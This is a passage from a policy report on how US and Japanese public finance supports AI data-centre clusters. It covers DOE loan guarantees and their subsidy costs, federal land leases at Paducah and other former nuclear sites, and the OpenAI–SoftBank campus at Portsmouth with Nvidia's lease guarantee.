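where pₜ is the chance that the borrower defaults in year t, Bₜ is what it then owes, Rₜ is the share of that debt the government recovers, Fₜ is the expected income from fees and charges, and r is the interest rate on Treasury debt. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the office, which the closing and monitoring fees are meant to cover. The risk-based charge is therefore what mainly offsets the expected losses.

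The White House (2026) credit tables list default rates before any recoveries, so a programme's loss rate can be much lower than its default rate. If 10 percent of a programme's lending defaults and the government recovers 90 percent of that amount, the loss is 1 percent of the lending.

The borrower must pay the subsidy cost by the time of the conditional commitment unless Congress has provided the money. According to the EFI Foundation's *Three Big Ideas for Modernizing DOE's Loan Programs*, the office may lend more than $300 billion across its programmes but has just under $4 billion to cover subsidy costs. Congress added only $1 billion for section 1706 in 2025, or 0.4 percent of the $250 billion it authorized. Most of the unspent money belongs to a separate programme for vehicle makers, and the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes a plan to cancel roughly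 $2.3 billion of it. The office can therefore make very large loans to safe borrowers, but can afford few risky ones unless the borrowers pay the subsidy cost.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for lawmakers, also uses a method called fair value. This method uses the same forecasts of defaults and recoveries but adds the extra return that private investors would demand for market risk, the risk that many loans default together in a recession or a crash. A loss in a crash hurts taxpayers more than an equal loss in good times, because tax revenue is falling and other claims on the government are rising. For commercial loans, CBO adjusts for this risk by multiplying expected losses by a factor based on market prices.

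The two methods can give very different results. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* shows that the $1.9 trillion of federal credit planned for that year would save the government $15.3 billion under the 1990 Act's method but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. The Energy Department's Title XVII loans for 2027, about $76 billion, would cost $7.1 billion at fair value, or 9 cents per dollar lent. CBO's other figures imply that the same loans would cost well under $1 billion under the 1990 Act's method.

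Supporters of the official method reply that the government never pays the extra return, so fair value overstates the effect on the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* warns that using fair value in the budget could make borrowing more expensive. But the adjustment matters a great deal for AI clusters, because a collapse in demand for AI would probably reduce share prices and tax receipts as well as hurt the developer.

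### A worked example

The following figures are an illustration. A developer wants to build a cluster costing $50 billion.

| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $30bn (60%) | $40bn (80%) |
| Owners' money | $20bn | $10bn |
| Interest rate | 9% | 5% |
| Yearly interest | $2.7bn | $2.0bn |

The guarantee halves the money the owners must put up and saves them $700 million a year in interest, even though they borrow $10 billion more. If the loan has a 20 percent chance of default, and a default would cost the government 60 percent of the loan, the government's expected loss is $40 billion × 0.2 × 0.6 = $4.8 billion, before discounting and fees.

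If the default comes after three years and the Treasury rate is 4 percent, the present value of that loss is $4.3 billion. At that Treasury rate, the borrower's 5 percent rate includes a risk-based charge of 0.625 percentage points, which brings in $250 million a year. Over a five-year loan, allowing for the chance that payments stop early, the charge is worth about $1.0 billion today. The credit subsidy cost is therefore about $3.2 billion, or 8 percent of the loan. If the market-risk adjustment raised the expected losses by half, the fair-value cost would be about $5.4 billion.

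This one cluster would use most of the subsidy money the loan office has for all its programmes. If the developer paid the $3.2 billion itself, the owners would need $13.2 billion in cash, still much less than the $20 billion they would need without a guarantee.

The 60 percent loss depends heavily on how fast the chips lose value. Suppose computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cluster's cost, the borrower defaults after three years without repaying any principal, and buyers in a weak market pay half of what the equipment and buildings would normally be worth.

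| Useful life of the equipment | Sale proceeds | Loss on the $40bn loan | Expected loss at a 20% chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | $17.9bn | 55% | $4.4bn |
| 5 years | $15.0bn | 63% | $5.0bn |
| 3 years | $8.3bn | 79% | $6.3bn |

In the last case, the equipment is worthless by the time of the default, and only the buildings and power connections have any value. Default would probably also be more likely, because a developer with outdated chips has less to sell.

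### Solyndra, Tesla and the overall record

The programme's best-known failure also involved technology that lost its value quickly. In September 2009 the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a Californian maker of cylindrical solar panels. The loan came under section 1705, a temporary part of Title XVII that expired in September 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy Loan Programs*. While Solyndra was building its factory, the price of ordinary silicon panels collapsed, and Solyndra's panels could not compete. In early 2011 its existing investors put in another $75 million, and the department agreed that this money would be repaid before the government's. Solyndra went bankrupt that September after drawing about $528 million, and the government recovered very little. The office's current guidance forbids it to rank behind other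 lenders.

Tesla borrowed $465 million in 2010 from the same office's programme for vehicle makers and repaid the loan in May 2013, nine years early. The department also held warrants, which gave it the right to buy about 3.1 million Tesla shares at roughly $7.50 each. With the shares trading near $87, the warrants would have been worth about $250 million, almost half of what the government had lost on Solyndra. But under the contract the warrants lapsed if Tesla repaid early, so taxpayers received only principal and interest.

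Overall, the office has lost little. The Department of Energy's *Portfolio* puts actual and estimated losses at $1.03 billion by 30 September 2025, or 2.1 percent of the $49.0 billion the office had paid out. Borrowers had also paid $6.2 billion in interest, but that is not profit, because the Treasury had to borrow the money it lent.

It is too early to tell whether recent loans are as safe as the loss rate suggests. The Department of Energy's *LPO Annual Portfolio Status Report* (2023) shows write-offs and losses on sales of $1.04 billion, or 3.3 percent of the $31.6 billion paid out by September 2022. The rate has since fallen because the office lent more, and the new loans have had little time to fail. Losses can also take years to appear in the accounts. Two years after Solyndra's bankruptcy, total write-offs were only $54 million.

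The office's record is an even weaker guide to AI clusters. In 2022, companies with investment-grade ratings owed 70 percent of the money at risk, and many of the projects were power stations that can sell electricity for decades. In the worked example, the expected loss is 12 percent of the loan, nearly six times the office's historical rate.

### Loans for power that data centres use

Since late 2025 the department has promoted its energy loans partly as help for AI. The largest loans are listed here, along with a Wyoming grid project.

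| Borrower or project | Amount | Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | $1.0bn | Closed, November 2025 | Restart of the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania |
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | $26.5bn | Closed, February 2026 | Power stations, batteries and power lines |
| Ten large reactors | $17.5bn | Offered, June 2026 | New nuclear plants |
| AEP Texas | Up to $3.26bn | Closed, July 2026 | About 2,800 miles of power lines |
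| Constellation and Alliant | Up to $10.1bn | Announced, October 2026 | 3.7 GW, including more output from existing plants |
| Wyoming Intertie | Up to $2.8bn | Conditional, November 2026 | Grid project |

Crane, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, closed in 2019. Microsoft has agreed to buy its power for 20 years (Dabbs, 2025, *DOE loans Constellation $1B to reopen Three Mile Island*). Constellation has pledged its full balance sheet to back the loan, according to the Department of Energy's *EDF Project*, so repayment does not depend on Microsoft or the reactor. The department made the conditional commitment and closed the loan in one step because it considered the company so strong.

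The loans to Georgia Power and Alabama Power, both owned by Southern Company, total $26.5 billion and are the largest in the Department of Energy's history. They will finance more than 16 GW of new or upgraded generating capacity and cut Southern's interest bill by over $300 million a year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026). That lowers the interest rate by about 1.1 percentage points. The developer's rate in the worked example falls by four points because the developer is a much riskier borrower than Southern's utilities.

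Southern's Jon Haygood told a House subcommittee that the loan programme remained valuable to customers as the company worked to meet "extraordinary AI-driven data center demand". But not every project in the $26.5 billion package serves data centres. Greg Beard, who heads the loan office, said staff would check that each one lowered costs for customers, including those linked to the largest data centres (the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*).

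AEP Texas has agreements that could add up to 41 GW of demand, according to *DOE closes up to $3.26B loan to AEP Texas* (Walton, 2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright drew the most direct link to AI when he presented the reactors as power for data centres in a race with America's adversaries (Bisnow's *Energy Secretary*). He also said the reactors' parts take three to five years to arrive, so the reactors will not help clusters that open in 2027 or 2028.

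If the data centres are never built, the utilities' shareholders and customers will usually lose money before the taxpayer does. A regulated utility can ask its state regulator to let it recover the cost of a plant through electricity bills, which is much of the reason lending to one is safe. Latitude Media reports that regulators in Georgia and Alabama have approved rate freezes because they feared that ordinary customers would pay for equipment built for data centres. The freezes expire after a few years, but the loans can run for up to 30 years.

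The loans that had closed by November 2026 came to nearly $31 billion, none of which pays for chips. The same sum would buy about 0.8 IT-GW of computing at Epoch AI's price. Electricity makes up only about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a cluster connected to the grid, so cheaper finance for power stations barely changes the total. The loans help developers mainly where they bring power to a site sooner.

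### Whether the law could cover a data centre

Title XVII can clearly finance a power station or grid connection that serves a data centre, but it probably cannot finance the building and the chips without a new reading of the law or an act of Congress. The law defines energy infrastructure as facilities used to produce, process, move or generate energy and critical minerals, and a data centre only consumes energy.

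The programme allows projects that "repurpose" disused energy infrastructure. A developer's best argument would be that a data centre on the site of a closed coal plant does this in the ordinary sense of the word. However, the department's guidance requires every project to be related to energy, and limits repurposing to industrial uses that the programme already covers. It gives the example of a factory for energy products on the site of an old gas plant. The department could rewrite its guidance without Congress, though opponents might then sue.

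The clause on reliable electricity supply is less promising because, under the guidance, projects with a weak or indirect connection to that supply are less likely to qualify. A developer also could not easily include the chips in a loan for a power station, because the office wants the assets in each project to work together rather than serve separate markets.

Section 1703 covers efficient ways of using energy, which might include a cooling system if the developer could show that the technology was new and reduced pollution. A section 1703 loan can last no more than 90 percent of the asset's useful life, or four and a half years for chips that last five. Section 1706 has no such limit, so if the department accepted a data centre under it, the law would allow a loan that lasted decades longer than the chips.

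So far officials have used the programme as if it covered only the power supply. Axios (2025) reported that in May 2025 a department official described combining cheap federal loans for nuclear or geothermal plants with data centres on the department's land. Even if the office interpreted the programme more broadly, a loss-making developer would have to show a reasonable prospect of repayment, most likely through long-term contracts with customers or a promise from a financially stronger company.

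### Would a guarantee be worth the cost?

Lenders consider only what the borrower will pay them. If frontier training in the United States strengthens national defence, or if other companies learn from it, the country gains more than the cluster's owners earn, and private investors may build too little. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the energy loans, describes a related "bankability gap" that keeps new technologies from reaching the market. The first reactor of a new design may never find a private lender, although later ones would if the first worked.

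This argument is weaker for AI clusters, because private lenders already finance them. Suppose the government guaranteed five clusters at a subsidy cost of $3.2 billion each, and companies would have built four of them anyway. Taxpayers would spend $16 billion to get one more cluster. A guarantee also does not secure the wider benefits by itself. If the aim is national defence, the contract has to give the government access to the computing power or a say in how the owner uses it.

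The main argument against a guarantee is moral hazard. Ignoring interest, suppose the owners of the $50 billion cluster can choose between two business plans. The cautious plan makes the business worth $55 billion. The risky plan gives an even chance of $76 billion or $10 billion, an average of only $43 billion.

| | Owners get from the cautious plan | Owners get, on average, from the risky plan |
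|---|---|---|
| $30bn of debt | $25bn | $23bn |
| $40bn of debt | $15bn | $18bn |

The owners prefer the cautious plan when the debt is $30 billion, but at $40 billion they prefer the risky one, because they keep the whole gain if it succeeds and lose only $10 billion if it fails. Private lenders would see this and refuse the loan, forbid the risky plan or charge more. A full guarantee removes their reason to do so, and the risky plan then costs the taxpayer $15 billion on average. When the Federal Financing Bank provides the money, the government is the only lender monitoring the borrower.

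Guarantees also attract weak borrowers, who gain the most from them. If the office charged every company the same, the safe ones would stay away. The risk-based charge is meant to prevent this, but nobody has much data on how often AI developers default.

So far the office has mostly avoided the problem by lending to strong utilities. This keeps losses down but weakens the case for lending at all, since these companies could borrow elsewhere for about a percentage point more. The economist Ryan Yonk told Congress that the programme had mainly helped large, politically connected corporations and made riskier ventures more likely to get money. The loans to Southern better fit the first complaint, and Solyndra the second. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the department did not prepare a cost-benefit analysis when it opened the programme to more kinds of project in 2025, though the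 department said it did not expect more credit risk.

### Ways to protect the taxpayer

Warrants would give the public a share of the gains. In the worked example, suppose success makes the owners' $10 billion stake worth $40 billion. If the government could buy 13 percent of the company at the original price, that right would be worth about $3.1 billion on average, roughly the subsidy cost. The United States took warrants in return for guaranteeing loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, and sold them for $311 million in 1983. Unlike Tesla's, new warrants would have to remain valid after early repayment, because the most successful borrowers can repay soonest. Warrants also do little about moral hazard, since they don't increase what the owners lose if the project fails.

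First-loss equity is money that absorbs losses before the government pays. If the owners put in $20 billion and the government guaranteed only $30 billion, the expected loss with five-year chips would fall from $5.0 billion to $3.0 billion. The owners would also have more reason to be careful. A supplier could provide part of this equity. A chipmaker, for example, can judge better than a government office how long its products will stay useful. However, a larger contribution from the owners removes much of a guarantee's appeal to a developer.

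Faster repayment would protect taxpayers even more. If the borrower repaid the $40 billion principal in five equal annual installments, it would owe $16 billion after three years. The expected loss would fall from $5.0 billion to $0.2 billion with five-year chips, and would be $1.5 billion with three-year chips. But the developer would have to pay $8 billion a year in principal, plus interest, and a company that could credibly promise that might not need a guarantee.

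## Energy Department land for private data centres

The Energy Department is also offering AI developers land, which puts far less public money at risk than a loan guarantee. It owns large tracts where the government once made material for nuclear weapons, and some still have the power lines and water supply that this work required. Under a programme that began in 2025, private companies would lease some of this land and pay for everything they build on it. By early December 2026, nobody had built a data centre at any of the programme's four sites, and no signed lease was publicly known.

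### From sixteen sites to four

President Biden promoted data centres on federal land in a January 2025 executive order, as Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* notes. The Trump administration kept the idea. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites and asked companies for their views, which prompted OpenAI's letter of 7 May. On 24 July it chose four: a former uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky; the Savannah River Site in South Carolina; Oak Ridge in Tennessee; and Idaho National Laboratory. The administration had originally said construction could begin by late 2025 and finish by the end of 2027, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

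The day before the department made its choice, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that add more than 100 MW of electricity demand for AI. It directs the Environmental Protection Agency to simplify its permitting, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). The same order told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support such projects financially. The Energy Department invited proposals for the Idaho site on 8 September and for the other three by early November.

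| Site | Developer | Data centre | Energy source | Tenant | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas, 2.6 GW of batteries | None named | Selected July 2026; nothing built |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW, gas first, then nuclear | None named | Lease talks since July 2026; nothing built |
| Oak Ridge | None | No plan | No plan | None | Proposals turned down for now; nothing built |
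| Idaho | None announced | No plan announced | Preference for new nuclear and other new technologies | None | Applications invited; nothing built |

### Paducah

The plant at Paducah enriched uranium until 2013. On 29 July 2026 the department picked Brookfield, an investment firm with more than $1 trillion of assets, to build and run a data centre there. It picked the power company NextEra to build and own the data centre's energy supply. The development would occupy about 785 acres of leased land, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026).

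The Paducah site would draw up to 1.8 GW and provide over 1.2 GW of computing capacity, according to NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026). If the second figure is IT power, as it probably is, Paducah would be slightly larger than New Carlisle is today. But it would be about half the size Microsoft's Fairwater should reach in 2028, and Paducah will not be complete until 2031 or 2032.

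The partners expect the site to serve "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies", according to Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). They have not named a tenant, which matters for the financing because lenders to a data centre usually rely on the tenant's rent. Without a named tenant, it is also unclear whether anyone will train a frontier model there.

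The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. At Epoch AI's price, 1.2 IT-GW of computing would cost about $46 billion. Newer chips, the gas plant and the batteries would add a lot to that, but other evidence also casts doubt on the department's figure. Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called Paducah "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure", which suggests that some of the money may go elsewhere. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke on Fox News of "tens of billions of dollars".

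The power may also arrive late. The data centre and batteries could start up in 2028, but the gas plant would not open before 2032, according to a fact sheet from the Paducah American Energy Hub (2026). The batteries only store electricity, and Big Rivers, the local wholesale utility, has about 1.1 GW of capacity for all its existing customers, so it could not supply the whole campus from its own plants. Until the gas plant opens, the data centre will have to stay small or use power from other suppliers. NextEra says it will add generation in stages as the campus grows.

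### Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, manages the Savannah River project. On 20 July 2026 it chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. NNSA (2026) stresses that this is not a final award. *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) lists the data-centre company DC BLOX among Amentum's partners. At Epoch AI's price, the 1 GW data centre would cost $27–38 billion, depending on whether the gigawatt refers to total or IT power.

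The department received proposals for Oak Ridge by its December 2025 deadline but has turned them down for now. Its spokesman Ben Williams told Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that it would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, where a campus resulted from a separate agreement. He gave no other reason and did not rule out a data centre at Oak Ridge later. The two parcels on offer may have been too small. They covered 95 and 150 acres, and OpenAI had told the department in May 2025 that it looks for at least 300.

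The Energy Department identified about 44,000 acres in Idaho, including land that the reactor company NuScale had already studied for a nuclear project it cancelled in 2023, according to Exchange Monitor. Those studies could save a nuclear developer some work. The department planned to announce its selection on 19 December 2025 but does not appear to have named anyone since. It favours projects that include new nuclear power, which may deter companies that want to open soon, but it also accepts plans to open a data centre first and add generation later.

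### What the lease gives and requires

The terms for Idaho are the most detailed the department has published. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the lease into three periods. The tenant gets 6 to 18 months to design the project, obtain permits and raise money, then one to two years to build. It can then operate for an initial term of ten years or more, with renewal after a formal review. Ten years is enough for two generations of chips but short for a power station, so lenders would probably want a longer term or a firm right to renew.

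Tenants pay rent mainly in cash, though they can offer in-kind payment. They may also propose to supply the government with computing power, but the department does not require it, so a developer could build a frontier cluster on federal land without owing the government any computing time. The department has not announced the rent or any computing commitment for Paducah or Savannah River.

The department offers no construction money or chips, and the lease does not include a guarantee. At Idaho, applicants must show that their projects are commercially viable without federal funding. They can also apply to the department's loan office without affecting the lease, so a power station on leased land could still receive a federal loan. When the department announced the Paducah project, Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky thanked Wright for a federal commitment "to back this project". Barr probably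 meant the lease, because the department describes the investment as privately funded.

Sites differ in what they offer developers. Paducah already has transmission lines, water, fibre-optic cables and roads. In Idaho, applicants must arrange their own grid connections, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). A nuclear site such as Savannah River has guards and restricted access, which would help protect valuable chips and models, but the project there must pass safety and security reviews that an ordinary industrial site would not need.

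The administration also hopes that using federal land will help developers get around growing local opposition to data centres, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centres, although these do not apply in the city of Oak Ridge.

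If a project fails, its owners and lenders lose their money and the government loses future rent. The tenant must pay for decommissioning, but the department would probably recover little from a bankrupt company that was set up for a single project. To cover those costs, the department would need a deposit, an insurance bond or a guarantee from the parent company before construction starts.

### What the land and the time are worth

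The land is worth very little compared with the cluster. Even at $100,000 an acre, a high price for rural Kentucky, the 785 acres at Paducah would be worth $79 million, or less than 0.2 percent of the $46 billion that the computing would cost. Epoch AI's cost model gives almost the same share.

Opening a data centre sooner is worth more to a developer than the land. On Epoch AI's figures, owning and running 1.2 GW of IT capacity costs about $10.2 billion a year. If revenue exceeded that cost by 10 percent, an extra year of operation would yield a profit of about $1 billion, some 13 times the value of the land. The gain would be smaller if the site also closed a year sooner, and larger if computing stayed so scarce that the owner could charge much more. But two extra years at this rate would still be worth less than 5 percent of the cost of the computing, and the developer would have to raise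 nearly as much money as before. By contrast, in the earlier example of a $50 billion cluster, a loan guarantee halved what the owners had to put in.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much time the programme saves. NextEra says the existing infrastructure at Paducah lets work start considerably sooner, which is plausible. But the government took 15 months to go from its first request for information to selecting a developer for Paducah, and the completion date is now about four years later than the administration's original target.

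### Contamination, power prices and the choice of developers

The department expects the cleanup at Paducah to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, ABC News reports. The work includes demolishing buildings and treating a large plume of polluted groundwater. Neither the department nor the companies have announced that the developers will contribute to the cost. The department says it can redevelop parts of the site while the cleanup continues. Tim Walsh, who runs the cleanup, said his office was advancing it "with urgency".

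West Kentucky Star reported that residents raised the issue at a public meeting on nuclear power, where many also objected to non-disclosure agreements that the city and county had signed with two companies investing on or near the site. The meeting was not about the data centre, but it suggests that some residents will distrust the project's promise of openness. The partners say the data centre and gas plant would use less than 5 million gallons of water a day, compared with the 30 million the old plant was designed to use.

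Local people also worry about their electricity bills. The partners reply that the data centre will pay the full cost of serving it, in line with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and that its surplus power will help bring prices down. The claim about prices is weak, because NextEra's total of 4.6 GW of "dedicated generation" includes 2.6 GW of batteries. With the data centre running at full power, the gas plant would have at most 0.2 GW to spare, and none before 2032.

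The first claim depends on the power contract, which the Kentucky Public Service Commission must still approve. If the data centre closed early, the contract would determine whether NextEra, Brookfield or Big Rivers' other customers paid for unneeded equipment. Those customers already cover about $11 million a year of a steel mill's electricity costs, or about $91 for each of 121,000 customers, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentuckians paid millions in electricity costs for a steel mill*. Paducah would be a far larger commitment. But the commission recently approved Big Rivers' contract with another data-centre developer, TeraWulf, after finding "adequate protections" for customers, News From The States reports. It could require similar terms at Paducah.

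The department says it judges proposals competitively, on technical readiness, finances and plans for permits. Outsiders cannot easily check this without seeing the rival offers or the rent. Barr said he had "personally advocated with the Secretary" for the Paducah project. That is a good reason to publish the comparison, though it does not show that Brookfield's offer was weaker. The department still has not publicly explained to the companies that bid at Oak Ridge why it preferred to spend its time elsewhere.

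## The OpenAI and SoftBank campus at Portsmouth, Ohio

The campus at Portsmouth, in southern Ohio, is the closest that public resources have come to supporting a frontier training cluster. The Energy Department is providing land at a former uranium plant, and Japan has agreed to finance $33.3 billion of gas-fired power stations. OpenAI plans to rent the data centres, partly for frontier training. But no government has promised to pay for the buildings or the chips, and the only guarantee on the buildings comes from Nvidia.

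### The plan of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the U.S. Energy and Commerce Departments announced a 10 GW data-centre campus in Pike County, on the site of a plant that enriched uranium during the Cold War. The developer is SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It plans to build 10 GW of new generation, including 9.2 GW from gas, according to the Energy Department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). SB Energy would also spend $4.2 billion on transmission lines with the utility AEP Ohio. The gas plants could meet the average demand of more than 11 cities the size of San Diego.

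SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said the campus would cost $500 billion (Bloomberg's *SoftBank’s Son Says Ohio Data Center to Be $500 Billion Project* (2026)). It should hold 8 IT-GW, which would cost $304 billion at Epoch AI's price. Newer chips explain much of the difference. Nvidia expects to earn $150–200 billion from each generation of equipment in the first 4.25 IT-GW (*Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*). That is $35–47 billion per IT-GW, compared with Epoch AI's $26 billion. At that rate, the first set of chips for the whole campus would cost $280–380 billion.

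| Part of the campus | Cost | Who pays | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | $33.3bn | Japanese state bank and private banks | Mainly the Japanese state |
| Transmission | $4.2bn | SB Energy | SB Energy, with some cover from Nvidia |
| Buildings for the first 4.25 IT-GW | Not published | SB Energy and its lenders | SB Energy, its lenders and Nvidia |
| Buildings for the other 3.75 IT-GW | Not published | SB Energy and its lenders | SB Energy and its lenders, unless Nvidia extends its guarantee |
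| Chips for the first 4.25 IT-GW | $150–200bn per generation | Not announced | OpenAI and whoever finances the chips |

Japan's contribution is about 7 percent of Son's total.

### Federal and private land

Much of the Portsmouth campus may stand next to the federal site, though officials presented it as a federal site. The U.S. Department of Energy is leasing land at the old plant to an affiliate of SB Energy, which will help pay for a faster cleanup, according to the department's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026). The first phase would occupy 189 acres of the federal site, according to the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026).

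In its permit applications, however, SB Energy identifies a little over 1,000 acres of private land for data centres and power plants, and it has options to buy that land, according to Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. That is more than five times the federal land in the first phase. OpenAI also describes the campus as a mixture of private and federal land. Neither SB Energy nor the department appears to have published how much of the computing will be on each.

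Even the federal lease may not be final, because the department was still working on it when it turned down the Oak Ridge proposals. If most of the data centres end up on private land, the government's main contribution will be access to power.

### Japan's loans

The money for the gas plants comes from a trade agreement. In July 2025 Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States, which in return capped its tariffs on most Japanese goods at 15 percent. At Epoch AI's price, that sum would buy about 14 IT-GW of computing. The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* lists AI among the sectors for investment, so the money could in principle pay for chips. At Portsmouth, though, the governments have announced Japanese funding only for power.

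The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state bank, signed the first loan for the plants in April 2026. It lent about $630 million to Japan Invest 3, a US company that JBIC part-owns and that will invest in the project. With the private banks' share, the loan totals $1.885 billion, according to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan’s 3 Megabanks, JBIC to Provide 250 B. Yen for U.S. Projects* (2026) lists the private lenders as MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho. Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI), a state insurer, covers their loans.

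The first loan is less than 6 percent of the $33.3 billion. Further loans will follow as the work progresses, according to *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment*. If JBIC keeps providing a third of the money, it will lend about $11 billion and the private banks about $22 billion. The Japanese state will carry nearly all the risk if NEXI insures the banks' loans in full, even though those loans are private money.

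Japan is financing other American power plants in the same way. In August 2026 JBIC (2026) announced a $2.4 billion loan for gas generation in Pennsylvania, with the Tokyo branches of Citibank and JPMorgan Chase as the private lenders. A similar $2.2 billion loan is for a Texas project that JBIC expects to supply data centres. A Japanese state insurer is protecting the American banks that lend to both projects.

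The memorandum is not legally binding. Japan can decline to fund a project, but it would then receive a smaller share of the proceeds for a time, and the United States could raise tariffs. The two governments set the investment period to end on 19 January 2029, the day before the next presidential inauguration. Portsmouth will not be complete until 2032, but Japan will have to put in the remaining $31 billion or so by the 2029 deadline unless the two governments extend it or treat the whole $33.3 billion as already committed.

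### Who owns and controls the power plants

The Energy Department says SB Energy will build the gas plants, and local reports describe them as SB Energy's investment. The memorandum gives the US government a larger role. The United States sets up a special company for each investment, and it or its appointees make the company's decisions as general partner. An office of the Commerce Department manages each investment.

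Both descriptions could be true. SB Energy could develop and operate the plants while the government-run company owns them, or SB Energy could own them and pass the profits on. Neither government has published the contract that would settle who owns the plants. Ownership matters in a default because the owner would decide whether to keep the plants running, sell them or find another customer.

It is a little clearer who controls the electricity. The memorandum commits the United States to seek buyers for what each project produces. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the US government controls the power. However, the plants will feed the public grid, and an affiliate of SB Energy will buy retail electricity for the campus. Nobody has disclosed the price or whether the affiliate will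 buy directly from the Japanese-funded plants.

The Commerce Department has not published rules for choosing who gets the power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in the decision, according to the same report, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him by July. The memorandum makes him chairman of the committee that recommends projects to the president, but it does not require a public tender for the electricity. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI made the best offer or what the losing companies would have paid.

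### How the two governments share the proceeds

Each year, Japan is due interest plus an instalment of principal, which is spread over 20 years or the plants' expected life, whichever is shorter. The two governments split the available cash equally until each has received the amount Japan is due. After that, the United States takes 90 percent. Japan provides the money, but the plants must pay out twice what Japan is due for the year before it receives that year's full amount.

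For example, suppose Japan invests the full $33.3 billion for 20 years at 5 percent interest. In the first full year, Japan would be owed about $1.7 billion in principal and the same in interest, or $3.3 billion in total. The plants would have to pay out $6.7 billion. Even if they ran at full power all year, they would need to earn $83 per megawatt-hour after fuel and other running costs. Epoch AI's cost model implies that a data centre pays roughly $50–60 per megawatt-hour for electricity, including fuel.

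Unless the campus pays an unusually high price for power, Japan will probably have to wait for part of its money. Any shortfall carries over to later years, so Japan would not necessarily lose that money. OpenAI might accept that price to get 8 IT-GW of computing in one place, because electricity is a small part of a cluster's cost.

### OpenAI's lease and Nvidia's guarantee

On 17 August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about 8 IT-GW for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres, and OpenAI will pay only for finished capacity. This protects OpenAI from building delays but leaves SB Energy and its lenders without rent during construction.

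OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, supplied largely over existing power lines. Microsoft's Fairwater should have almost three times as much by then, so Portsmouth will not rank among the largest sites until the new gas plants and transmission lines open. OpenAI expects the remaining capacity by 2032. At its full 8 IT-GW, Portsmouth would be nearly eight times the size of New Carlisle today.

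SB Energy's landlord companies agreed to sign the leases only if Nvidia gave a guarantee. Nvidia says the leading AI developers are growing faster than their finances can support and lack the long credit history that lenders want. It therefore promised a residual value guarantee of up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 IT-GW. The guarantee applies only if OpenAI defaults.

The quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed on 26 August gives the main terms. Each of the nine construction phases has its own lease, and the guarantee for a phase generally starts when its lease does. The guaranteed amount falls over the 20 years. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, but Nvidia has redacted the required rating.

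The cap is about $25 billion per IT-GW, roughly double what Epoch AI estimates for the building, land and power connection. The guarantee also covers some power and transmission costs, which probably explains much of the gap, but Nvidia has not published a breakdown of the $105 billion. The guarantee does not cover OpenAI's chips.

In return, the guaranteed buildings must use Nvidia's equipment for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. According to its press release, Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in OpenAI's landlord, SB Energy, in which SoftBank and OpenAI already hold shares (Nvidia (2026)).

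Constantin reported in July that critics called the planned financing circular, meaning that Nvidia was using its own money to create demand for its chips. Nvidia replied in August that the financing was not circular because OpenAI would pay the rent. That answer is fair if OpenAI can pay from its revenue, but OpenAI says it will also use money raised from investors, so the rent may partly depend on their continued enthusiasm for AI.

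### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for the lease and the debt on the data centres, and was also considering up to $350 billion of finance for OpenAI's chip purchases. The August agreement did not include the chip finance.

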